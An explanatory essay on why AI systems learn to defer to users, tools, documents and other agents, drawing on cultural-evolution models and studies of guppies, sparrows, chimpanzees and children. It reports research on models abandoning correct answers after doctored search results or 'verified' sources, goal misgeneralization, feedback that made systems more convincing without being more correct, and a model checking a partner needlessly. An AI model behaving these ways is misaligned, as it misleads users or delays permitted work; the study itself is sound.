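# When AI systems defer to others and should not: what models of social learning predict

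## What is learned deference, and how can it misgeneralize?

Learned deference is an AI system's tendency, learned in training, to adopt another's answer, action or instruction in place of its own. Training can produce this tendency unintentionally. If users mostly know what they want, retrieved documents are mostly relevant and calculators are mostly right, a system that follows them scores well and learns to keep following them. This becomes a problem when the system continues to follow a source that is no longer worth following.

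Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week in early March 2026. In one of them, Amazon wrote afterwards, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its own systems for letting a user's error spread too far, and rejects AI as the cause. The wider story is in dispute. As Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts, the Financial Times saw an internal document that first listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a run of incidents and then lost that line, while Amazon insists that only one incident involved AI tools at all. Whoever is right about that, the one admitted case has two links in it: the tool relied on the wiki, and the engineer relied on the tool. Company wikis are normally good things to rely on. This one had gone out of date, and neither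 the tool nor the engineer caught it. (Amazon has not explained how the tool came to trust the page, so training may or may not be the culprit.)

### Social information and deference

The wiki is social information, which means anything an agent learns from what others do, say or obtain, rather than from its own evidence. Biologists use the term in much the same way. *Social Information Transmission in Animals*, a review, applies it to the behaviour of others and the products of that behaviour, and contrasts it with what an animal learns by trial and error. Individual learning means finding things out for oneself, by trial, observation or reasoning. According to *Sequential phenotypic constraints on social information use in wild baboons*, personal information is usually reliable but takes time and effort to collect, while social information is easier to get but more likely to be out of date.

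A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets most of its information from text that people wrote, so its own information is hard to separate from other people's. We can use timing instead, and define the model's private answer as the one it gives before it sees anyone else's. The source is the person, tool, document or other agent whose answer it then sees.

Cultural evolution is the study of how behaviour spreads by copying. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* defines its subject as the change over time in how common different variants of a socially transmitted trait are. These traits can be skills, beliefs or any other information that passes between individuals. Researchers in the field ask when it is better to copy a solution from others and when it is better to find one independently, a question that *Higher frequency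 of social learning in China than in the West* traces through formal models and laboratory experiments. A social learning strategy is a rule about when and whom to copy, such as "copy the majority" or "copy when uncertain".

An agent defers when it lets a source's answer replace its own reasons. If it weighs the answer against its own evidence and ends up agreeing, it has used social information without deferring. Much of the difficulty with deference is that an observer can't tell these two cases apart as long as the source is right.

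Whether an AI should defer also depends on whether it is deferring about a fact or an action. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly states a museum's closing time, then changes its answer because a web page gives a different, "verified" time. The agent is deferring about a fact, which nobody has the right to decide. If the user wants a ticket for Monday and the agent books it despite thinking Monday a poor choice, the agent is deferring about an action. That may well be right even if the agent's doubts are sound, because the user has the right to plan the visit.

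Even deference about facts may be more than one habit. Kumar and Chopra gave models trivia questions along with a wrong answer, which they attributed either to a verified source or to a user claiming expertise. In seven of eight models, the source note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right unaided, and in most models it overturned more than the user's claim did. In three model families whose internals outsiders can inspect, they then suppressed the pattern of internal activity that went with the source note. Agreement with the wrong source fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while agreement with the wrong user changed far less. So a model trained not to give in to users may still give in to a web page, and a single score for "deference" would not show this difference.

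### Two functions with the same score

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) best explains why a system would keep deferring when deferring no longer works. It describes training as a search through a family of functions that turn inputs into outputs, selecting one by its score on the training data. Two functions can both score well on that data and still give different outputs on the inputs that turn up in use, so even correct feedback may not determine which one training produces. That depends on which solutions the model and training method tend to favour, and partly on luck, such as the random numbers the model starts from.

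The danger grows with distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which the model had to evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the two unknown values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?", waited for the reply, and answered 8. The dialogues fit the intended rule, "ask for what is missing", and "ask the user before answering" equally well, and Gopher's behaviour matched the second. In their best-known case, an agent learned to follow an expert guide and kept following when the guide went the wrong way.

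*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the point formally: if a training environment leaves two goals indistinguishable, training in it may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere. Both works claim only that this may happen. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their account does not predict which function a given training run will produce, only that either could result.

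### A worked example

Suppose an agent answers questions with two options and is right 70% of the time on its own. It can also see the answers of a source that is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The agent and the source will disagree on 32% of questions, and the source will be right in 89% of those disagreements. Always copying the source gives 95% accuracy, and no way of combining the two answers does better.

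Suppose one agent always copies, while another copies only sources that have proved reliable. The second agent keeps a record of how the source has done and goes back to its own answer if the record drops below 70%. While every source is good, both agents copy every time and score 95%, so a developer could not tell them apart even by reading every answer they gave.

Then the source's accuracy drops to 40%. "Always copy" now scores 40%, 30 points worse than if the agent had never had a source. "Copy sources that have proved reliable" eventually returns to 70%, but a longer good record delays the recovery. If the record covers the last 20 answers, about ten questions from the bad period are enough, on average, to bring the source's measured accuracy below the threshold for copying. If it covers a whole history of 1,000 answers at 95%, the agent needs more than 800 further questions before it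 stops copying.

A quicker warning sign is how often the agent's private answer differs from the source's, which rises from 32% of questions to 54% after the drop. An agent could notice this without anyone marking its answers, provided it forms a private answer at all.

(A 40% source still carries some information. With two options, doing the opposite of what it suggests is right 60% of the time. But the agent alone does better than that, so ignoring the source is the best policy until its accuracy falls below 30%. With three or more options inversion gets weaker, because, as *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* points out, knowing what to avoid rules out only one option at a time.)

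Including a few bad sources in training won't solve the problem if they are too rare. If 1% of training questions come with a source that is right only 40% of the time, even a perfectly selective rule beats "always copy" by only 0.3 of a percentage point overall, and training rarely finds the exact optimum. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a goal a proxy if it leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations and to different behaviour in some others. With scores running from 0 to 1, let ε be the margin by which training may fall short of the best score, and α the share of training situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy that fully pursues the proxy when deployed would have scored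 within ε of the best score in training.

The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, and their experiments produced it. A simulated mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. Under the standard training method, the mouse kept heading for that corner in new mazes until the cheese lay elsewhere in around 10% of the training mazes. In a variant where the decoy was a dish instead of the corner, 1% was enough. The share of such examples needed therefore varies with the task, and we don't know how often a language model would have to encounter bad sources in training to learn when not to defer.

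### Three ways to go wrong

Not every failure after a distribution shift is of this kind. A system may simply lose its competence. When Shah and colleagues turned their navigating agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drew the contrast between such failures and goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The usual illustration, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* retells, is an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully made its way to the old place and ignored the coin. ("Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require that the system represent a goal internally or want anything.)

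In misspecification, by contrast, the training feedback itself rewards the wrong behaviour. The same safety report cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Sycophancy, or endorsing a user's mistaken view, is a case of misspecification to the extent that the people who rate answers reward agreement.

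When an agent copies a wrong answer from a source, its private answer, the one it gives without the source, helps to identify the cause. If the private answer is right, the agent had the competence and deference caused the error. This happens often. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that all 14 models they tested could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored search results. The private answer cannot distinguish goal misgeneralization from misspecification, because that depends on what the training rewarded. If only correct answers earned reward, the copying is a misgeneralized habit. If agreement with the retrieved page earned reward whether or not the page was right, the reward was misspecified and the model learned what it was trained to do.

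Outsiders rarely know whether training rewarded a model's misplaced deference or the model misgeneralized from sound feedback, and insiders may not know either. Shah and colleagues considered InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. But its raters had been told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have favoured such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been noisy. Shah and colleagues left the case open, and claims that a commercial model's deference is misgeneralized deserve the same caution.

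We can observe whether a model's deference depends on the quality of the source. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The Gemma model went along with the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%. Qwen's rate stayed between 26% and 28% at every stated accuracy, and GPT's between 7% and 10%. Gemma's pattern roughly matches the selective rule, while Qwen's looks like copying that ignores the quality of the source. However, the models were only told the source's accuracy in the prompt and had no track record to judge it by.

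*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) came closer to providing a track record, using 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three points in 314 of them. The other six models tended to err by checking too much. In 32 scenarios where a check was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29. Evidently, not every model defers too much. However, the scenarios stated how partners behave and how bad each mistake would be, which a model in ordinary use has to work out for itself.

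### What can change between training and use

In the 70/95/40 example, deference fails because the source gets worse. It can also fail when the source's interests diverge from the learner's, when the world changes and the source's knowledge becomes outdated, when several sources stop being independent, or when the learner comes to know more than the source.

A source whose interests differ from the agent's may still be well informed. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* models learners whose best option sometimes differs from that of the individuals they watch, with no deceit involved. In the two-option example, suppose the source picks the option that is best for itself 95% of the time. If its best option differs from the agent's on more than about 28% of questions, copying it is less accurate than the agent's own judgment, which is right 70% of the time.

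Ants looking for a new nest can follow a scent trail with little risk that the ants that laid it had different interests or that its information is out of date. The scouts that lay the trail are nest-mates and want the same thing, and *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* explains that because the scent fades, a trail that still exists is recent. Wiki pages and the notes that AI agents pass to one another do not fade. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) used such notes to study staleness directly in *The Delegation Danger Band*. Their receiving agent always had enough raw evidence to work out the answer, and it also got a correct note and up to 32 copies of an older conclusion that the correct note had replaced. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 66% of the time on the evidence alone and about 47% with all the stale copies added, while larger models of the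 same family did better with the notes than without. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note, all four models they tested this way followed the stale conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases, even though they still had the evidence against it. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but within that range the more capable ones were no better protected when nothing marked the old note as out of date.

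Loss of independence is harder to spot. If three sources that are each right 70% of the time answer separately and all agree, they are right in 93% of cases. If two of them have copied the third, the figure is 70%. Each source is still right 70% of the time, so an agent that tracks each source's accuracy separately would see no change.

In the last shift, the agent improves while the source stays the same. Suppose a new version of the agent is right 97% of the time on its own and the source is still right 95% of the time. "Always copy" now lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and so does "copy sources that have proved reliable", because the source is still well above the 70% threshold. To avoid this loss, the agent would have to compare the source's record with its own current one. This may be the most common of the five shifts, because developers replace their models every few months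 while the wiki and the search tool stay much the same.

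## When does copying others pay, according to cultural evolution?

Copying benefits the copier when it is easier than finding out for oneself and the people copied still know what works. The second condition depends on how many others are copying. The earlier example assumed that the source was 95% accurate, but in a population whose members learn from one another, somebody has to find things out first, and each additional copier leaves one fewer person doing so.

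*Does Biology Constrain Culture* (Rogers, 1988) introduced the standard model of this problem. Rogers used an imaginary species, the snerdwump, to test many researchers' assumption that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must raise fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. Some snerdwumps learn individually and always find the right behaviour, but the learning itself reduces their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

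### Rogers' paradox

The version below follows *Model 18*, an online modelling tutorial, in letting individual learners sometimes fail. The right behaviour has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one has a payoff of 0. A share x of the population learns individually. These learners find the right behaviour with probability p, and learning reduces their payoff by c whether or not they succeed. Everyone else copies a random member of the last generation, with no reduction in payoff. Between generations, the world changes with probability u, which makes everything the last generation knew wrong.

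Let q be the average share of the population with the right behaviour. A copier gets it only if the person copied had it and the world has since stayed the same, which happens with probability (1 − u)q. Adding up both groups gives

q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − u)q, and therefore q = xp / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − x)).

Individual learners earn p − c, whatever anyone else does. Copiers earn (1 − u)q, which falls as x falls.

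Suppose individual learners are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), learning reduces their payoff by 0.2 (c = 0.2), and the environment changes in one generation out of ten (u = 0.1). Individual learners then earn 0.6. A lone copier among them earns 0.72, because 80% of the people around it are right and what those people know stays correct nine times in ten. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers earn less as it does. They earn 0.65 when half the population copies and 0.38 when nine in ten do, because most of them are then copying other copiers and the information goes back many generations. The population settles where both groups earn the same, which happens when one third learn individually (x = 1/3) and two thirds copy. Everyone then earns 0.6, the same as when nobody copied.

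Researchers call this Rogers' paradox, although Deffner and McElreath (2022) remark in *When does selection favor learning from the old* that it contradicts only many people's intuition. Selection favours copying as long as copiers get a higher payoff than individual learners, regardless of how their copying affects everyone else. In the example, the average payoff would be highest, at 0.63, if about 59% of the population learned individually, but copying spreads past that point until the gain in average payoff is gone.

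When each agent can mix the two kinds of learning, agents do better than if nobody copied, but they still copy more than is best for the group. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) models agents looking for one good option that occasionally moves. An agent that doesn't know where the good option is either searches at random or copies an agent that does. With ten agents and success rates of 30% for searching and 80% for copying, the model's stable level of copying is 71% of attempts. Agents then know the good option 64% of the time, against 60% if nobody copies. At 48% copying, they would know it 67% of the time, but no agent has a reason to copy that little. Economists call this free-riding on other people's exploration. The experimental evidence on whether people explore less in groups is mixed, according to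 *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review from March 2026.

Suppose the environment starts to change more often, so that u rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the population has no time to adjust. With x still at 1/3, q drops to 0.5 and copiers' payoff falls to 0.35, well below the 0.6 they would get by learning for themselves. Copying can spread among individual learners only if (1 − u)p is greater than p − c, which means that u must be less than c/p, or 0.25 here. Given time, selection would therefore eliminate copying at u = 0.3 and return everyone to 0.6. The loss arises entirely because the population still copies as much as it did when u was 0.1. This lag is the closest thing in Rogers' model to learned deference.

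When most of a population copies, its behaviour rarely stays suited to the environment for long. Rogers calculated that for 90% of the creatures in his model to be copiers while the correlation between behaviour and environment stayed at 0.9, the environment could change only once every 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years in human terms.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers concluded that something missing from his model must make human culture useful, and he listed what it might be. His snerdwumps do not prefer to copy successful individuals or useful behaviours, improve on what they copy, or choose how to learn based on the quality of their information. Most later work adds one of these abilities to the model.

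Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner that copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If s = (1 − u)q is the chance that a copied behaviour is right, this learner has an expected payoff of s + (1 − s)(p − c). That is never less than p − c, because at worst copying fails and the learner does what an individual learner would have done anyway. Such learners also produce new information when the old information goes out of date, which a population of pure copiers cannot do.

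The reverse order also works. A conditional learner tries to solve the problem itself first and copies only if that fails. Both kinds of learner end up right equally often, but the conditional learner incurs the cost c every time. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Who is learning, and how | World changes in 10% of generations | World changes in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns individually | 0.60 | 0.60 |
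| Copiers, where a third of the population learns individually | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Everyone learns individually first and copies if that fails | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Everyone copies first, checks, and learns individually if the copy is wrong | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The same, but the check catches only half of the wrong copies | 0.85 | 0.64 |

In the simulations of *Model 18*, critical learners take over almost completely, and only mutation keeps a few other learners in the population. Enquist and colleagues found the strategy stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

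The weak point is the check. The model assumes that a learner can tell, at no cost, that a behaviour is wrong without yet knowing which one is right. That is reasonable for food that makes you ill and much less so for a date in a history book. The last row of the table shows what happens when the check is poor. In a slowly changing world it hardly matters: a population of critical learners beats a population of individual learners as long as the check catches more than about 17% of wrong copies. When the world changes in 30% of generations, it has to catch more than 45%. (These figures assume that the check never rejects a right answer, so the real requirement is higher.)

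*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) found that indiscriminate copying beat both the critical and the conditional strategy under some conditions. It simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where they could learn from neighbours and leave offspring in adjacent positions. Indiscriminate copying could also spread when it pulled the average payoff below what individual learners earned. That is worse than Rogers' result, in which copying eventually leaves the average payoff no lower than individual learners' payoff.

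### Copying people who do well

Copying can also help a population when learners copy the most successful of several people, which is called payoff-biased copying. Suppose the world has just changed and only 1% of the population learns individually. If everyone else copies at random, it takes until the 69th generation for 40% of the population to have the right behaviour. If each copier instead compares two people and copies whichever is doing better, the population passes 40% in the seventh generation. A very small number of individual learners can then support a large number of copiers. With no individual learners, neither kind of copying helps, because nobody has a better behaviour to copy.

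In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues reported a computer tournament whose results supported copying more strongly than expected. Entrants submitted strategies for a game with many possible behaviours whose payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could try something new, observe someone else or use a behaviour it already knew. Theory at the time favoured a balance between trying new behaviours and observing others. The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others and gave old information less weight than new. As Nakayama and colleagues recount, it beat entries that combined both kinds of learning, and the usual explanation is that social learning filters information.

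Agents in the tournament normally used the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out their earlier failures before anyone could copy them. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a good behaviour, an agent that has made five attempts and now uses the best of them has a good behaviour 67% of the time. Copying that agent gives an observer the benefit of all five attempts. This works only if the agent could tell which attempt went best, and only until the payoffs change, which is presumably why discounting old observations helped discountmachine.

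Death can also filter out wrong behaviour. Deffner and McElreath added age groups to Rogers' model and found that the paradox remained. But when the right behaviour also improved survival, older individuals were more often right because many of those who had been wrong had died. In one comparison, 98% of the population became copiers under these conditions, versus 38% when the right behaviour affected only the number of offspring. The population with more copiers took longer to recover from a change, but eventually reached a higher level of adaptation than individual learning alone could produce, because each new generation learned from survivors.

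All this requires people to see who is successful. When they can't, they often copy people with high prestige instead. *Formalising prestige bias* explains that this amounts to copying successful people if prestige and success are closely correlated, but that otherwise it can spread behaviour that doesn't benefit the people who adopt it.

### Which kinds of uncertainty favour copying?

Whether uncertainty favors copying others depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (Turner, Moya and colleagues, 2023) separates four sources of uncertainty in a single model. All the agents learned by trial and error during their lives, but some started with the payoff estimates of a successful member of the previous generation. They treated each estimate as no more than one observation, so experience could overrule it. Turner and colleagues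 ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and counted how often this form of social learning took over the population.

Social learning was less common when the world changed faster, as in Rogers' model, but more common when there were more possible behaviours, because trial and error takes longer when there is more to try. The second effect could outweigh the first, so with many options social learning sometimes took over even when the best behaviour was more likely than not to change between generations. A change was much more harmful when there were only two options, because the previous generation had mostly settled on the one that was now wrong, and those who learned from it started out biased against the right one.

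Having fewer chances to learn in a lifetime usually favoured social learning too. The fourth source of uncertainty, small differences between good and bad payoffs, made individual learning harder, which should favour copying. But it also made the information passed on less reliable and the choice of strategy less important, so selection for or against social learning became weak.

These agents coped with outdated information better than Rogers' copiers because they went on learning after they had copied. Social learning in this model gives individual learning a starting point and does not replace it. (Individual learning also costs nothing here, so Turner and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to settings where finding out is expensive.)

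The value of copying also depends on whether the world changes over time or differs from place to place. A change over time makes everyone's knowledge out of date at once, whereas a move makes only the newcomer's knowledge wrong. Suppose that in each generation a tenth of adults move somewhere their old behaviour is wrong, and that no one learns individually. If the young copy adults at random, the share with the right behaviour shrinks by a tenth per generation. If they look at two adults and copy the one doing better, the share stays at about 99%. This rule doesn't help after a single change that affects the whole world, because both adults are wrong.

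A newcomer should copy the locals, but people should not copy others in their community when a recent change has made everyone's knowledge out of date. Age can help indicate how current someone's knowledge is. In Deffner and McElreath's simulations, copying the young could serve as a compromise between copying and learning alone, while a preference for copying the old evolved only when copying was prone to error.

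### When the majority is out of date

Conformity in these models usually means copying whatever most people do. This works well when most people are right, since one person's mistakes rarely decide the majority. Suppose there are two behaviours, and the environment has just changed which one is better. A third of the population learns individually and gets it right 80% of the time, while everyone else looks at three people and copies the majority. If the environment then stays the same, 92% of the population ends up with the right behaviour, compared with 80% if the copiers each copied one random person instead. If only 10% learn individually, the right behaviour passes 40% in seven generations under random copying. Under conformity it gets stuck at about 11%, because it never becomes common enough to be the majority in most samples of three.

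*Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance* (2021) finds a threshold of this kind in a more general framework. Above a critical proportion of social learners, an option can prevail in the group regardless of its merit.

*Meta-control of social learning strategies* found that copying the successful adapted best to a change when the environment was fairly certain, while copying the majority earned more when uncertainty was high. This makes sense if one person's success may have been luck, since a majority tends to average luck out. But a majority doesn't do this if its members have copied each other, and a few early mistakes can then spread through the whole group, which researchers call an information cascade.

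Copying does the most harm when a large change follows a long stable period. Whitehead and Richerson (2009), also using simulations, showed that where large changes are rare, individual learning can disappear from a population because for a long time nobody needs it. When the change comes, behaviour no longer follows the environment, and the population may collapse or die out. Conformist copying made this more likely. Turner and colleagues found a milder version of this loss of individual learning. Under some settings, a few stable generations in a row were enough for social learners to take over completely, even though a population without any would have done better on average. The equations for Rogers' paradox leave out this danger because they use long-run averages, whereas a real population has to survive each change as it happens.

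A behaviour can also spread even if it harms the people who adopt it. According to *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, this happens when people imitate it so much more often than its useful rivals that the extra copying outweighs the harm. Suppose learners see one remedy twice as often as another, but 40% of its users die or give up before anyone can copy them. The remedy still gains 20% on its rival in every generation, and can go from 1% of users to about half in 25 generations. Copiers choosing at random have no defence against this, but critical learners do if the harm shows up soon enough for them to notice. The more people copy without checking, the more anyone stands to gain by producing something easy to copy, whether or not it is useful.

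A serious objection to reading too much into such cases is that better rules should eventually replace a copying rule that keeps harming its users. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* makes this argument against theories in which people blindly follow the majority or the prestigious, and suggests that such rules may have served people well in the past but fail in new situations. People may even learn their copying rules from the rewards those rules bring, as *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* proposes. On this view, harmful copying is mostly temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly the rule can change.

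### Able enough to have something worth copying

If copying makes up for not being able to work things out, the least able learners should gain the most from it. But when learners copy peers who are just as limited, they should gain less. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, used a simulation to test which effect is stronger.

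Taylor-Davies simulated foragers deciding which mushrooms to eat. Each species had between two and six features, such as cap colour or spots, and a hidden rule based on some of these features determined which species were poisonous. Taylor-Davies varied how many features an agent could perceive at a time (its capacity), then placed one social learner and one individual learner in a population of individual learners and compared how long the two survived. The social learner's advantage was greatest at intermediate capacity, because no one had anything worth copying when capacity was very low and few needed to copy when it was high. Selection for social learning followed roughly the same pattern when Taylor-Davies let whole populations evolve.

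The form of copying also mattered. Some social learners copied another agent's decision to eat or discard the mushroom, while others treated the other agent's opinion as evidence and updated their own beliefs about the rule. In simple environments with low capacity, the learners who updated their beliefs lived shorter lives than agents who ignored social information, because a wrong belief, unlike a single wrong action, also affects later decisions. But agents who only copied actions added nothing to what the group knew, so their spread made Rogers' problem worse.

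Capacity also changed whom it was best to copy. Copying the fittest worked better among less capable agents, because a few got lucky and knew much more than the rest, while the majority was often wrong. Conformity did better among more capable agents, because most of their opinions were better than chance. Both rules benefited from the assumption that agents could identify the majority or the fittest individual without error.

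### What to expect of AI systems, and where the models may not apply

These models suggest that an AI agent should defer more when its own evidence is poor and less when the world changes fast, and that some independent learning has to continue however good the sources are. To test the first point, one could give an agent the same source on questions it gets right half the time alone and on questions it gets right nine times in ten, and see whether it defers more on the first set. For the second, an undated web page deserves less trust about a museum's opening hours, which can change, than about the year the museum was founded, so an agent that follows both equally is ignoring the rate of change. For the third, one could check whether an agent still works out its own answer when a source is available, and whether a group of agents includes any that work without seeing the others' results.

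The mushroom simulations suggest refining the first prediction so that what counts is how much better the source is than the agent. A weak model has little to gain from equally weak copies of itself. It can gain more from a calculator, whose accuracy does not depend on the model's. A calculator also does not become less accurate when more agents rely on it, so Rogers' paradox does not arise. The paradox returns once AI systems learn from each other, or from text by people who relied on AI. Researchers have since added an AI system to Rogers' population to study this.

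These are predictions about what selection would favour given enough time, and a trained model may not meet the conditions. Critical learners and payoff-biased copiers can both see whether a behaviour succeeds, but an AI system that passes on a wrong date from a document usually gets no signal of the error. Some tasks do provide feedback, such as programming, where an agent can run the code and see if it works. If being able to check matters as much as the table above suggests, misplaced deference should be rarer on those tasks.

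The models also assume that learning continues. Snerdwumps with an outdated strategy leave fewer offspring, and Turner and colleagues' agents keep revising what they copied. In most current AI systems, the learned parameters stay fixed between training runs. An AI system can still adapt within a conversation if it detects that a source is unreliable, and developers can correct its behavior in the next version. Until one of these happens, it is like the copiers who earned 0.35, following a rule that was right for the world it was trained in.

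A more general limitation is that these agents are simple. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* that people infer what others want and believe, and can even learn something useful from a failed attempt. Language models can at least read the reasons a source gives for its answer, which the agents in these models cannot. This could make language models more selective than those agents, but it also gives a persuasive but mistaken source more ways to mislead them.

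Finally, copying worked so well in the tournament because demonstrators' payoffs depended on their own behaviour, so they used the best behaviour they had. In Deffner and McElreath's populations, individuals who were wrong tended to die before anyone could copy them. Many of the sources that AI systems rely on, such as search tools, face no penalty for wrong answers.

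## Do people and animals stop copying when it no longer pays?

Selection may need many generations to correct a bad copying rule, which is longer than any individual lives. But in experiments with fish, birds, apes and people, many individuals give up a copied behaviour when it is a poor choice, especially if they can find out for themselves what works. Others carry on, sometimes because following has a benefit unrelated to the task, and sometimes because copying has kept them from learning anything better.

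### Guppies and sparrows

Laland and Williams (1998), in *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, trained small groups of guppies to take either a short route to a feeder or a long one that used more energy, then gradually replaced the trained fish with untrained ones. Three days after the last trained fish had gone, the group's choice of route still depended strongly on which route the original fish had learned. Untrained guppies that swam with long-route fish were also slower to learn the short route than guppies that foraged alone.

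The fish may have known that the short route was better even when they followed others along the long one. Bates and Chappell (2002), in *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy*, repeated the experiment and also tested each untrained fish by itself. In a group, these fish took the long route more often than chance would predict. Alone, they tended to take the short one. Bates and Chappell suggest that staying with the shoal may be worth the extra swimming, so the long route is a mistake only if we consider just food and energy. Reluctance to leave the group may also explain some of the slow learning in the original experiment.

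Guppies learning to escape from danger behaved in much the same way. Brown and Laland (2002), in *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, found that untrained fish overwhelmingly used the demonstrators' escape route while the demonstrators were there. Once the demonstrators were gone, the untrained fish used either route equally often, but they still escaped faster than fish that had never had proper demonstrators. They had learned to escape faster without keeping an arbitrary preference for the demonstrators' route.

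House sparrows can go on copying even when they could switch without leaving the flock. In *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*, Marković, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023) let six birds at a time feed from a board of 144 covered wells. One colour and one shape on the covers each meant a 50% chance of finding seeds. Four of the birds had learned to use only one of these cues, such as the colour, so there was less competition for the wells with the right shape. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, newcomers that already knew how to open the covers learned to prefer the less crowded wells. Marković and colleagues left out that preliminary training, so the two newcomers in each group also had to learn how to open the covers. Most of these newcomers stuck to the cue they had seen others use, even after they had done better with the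 alternative. Sparrows can easily learn by themselves which markings mean food, but needing others to learn how to open the covers seems to have made these birds copy the choice of cue too.

### Children who copy useless steps

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) reports an experiment in which 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four watched a demonstrator get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a tool into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing because a barrier lay underneath, and then used the tool to pull the reward out through the front. One box was opaque and the other was transparent, so observers could see the tool hit the barrier only in the second. The table gives the median share of tool insertions that went into the top hole.

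| Who, and which box they had first | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless step until they could see that it was useless. Those that began with the clear box mostly went on leaving the step out when the box was opaque, presumably because they remembered what they had seen. The children copied it throughout, although the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room. (Each row covers only six chimpanzees or eight children, so the contrast matters more than the exact percentages.)

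Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps by first training them to spot such steps. The 63 children were aged three to five. For example, an experimenter would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praise the child for calling the tapping silly. The same experimenter then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step. The trained children performed that step far more often than children who had to open the object without watching anyone, and the children best at spotting useless steps during training copied just as much as the rest.

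The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and asked them, as a favour, to check quickly whether the toys were back in place. The children copied about as much as before on two of the three objects. They copied less on the third, but still operated the useless mechanism four times as often as children who hadn't seen a demonstration. Even a direct warning that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" made no significant difference in a separate group of 29.

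Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as evidence of how an object works. This is usually sensible, because most deliberate actions have a purpose and many everyday devices hide their workings. If they are right, though, copying would change the child's private answer. A guppy can take the short route when it is alone, but a child who now believes the useless step is necessary will perform it even when alone and with good reason to hurry.

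Other researchers think children know the step is useless and copy it for social reasons, such as fitting in or following what they take to be the rules. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children, aged five to eight, with familiar objects that needed very little working out. Older children copied useless actions more, the opposite of what we would expect if the children were simply confused. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, add that the children who copied in that experiment were more likely to call the action silly afterwards. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the children used the method of whichever adult had stayed.

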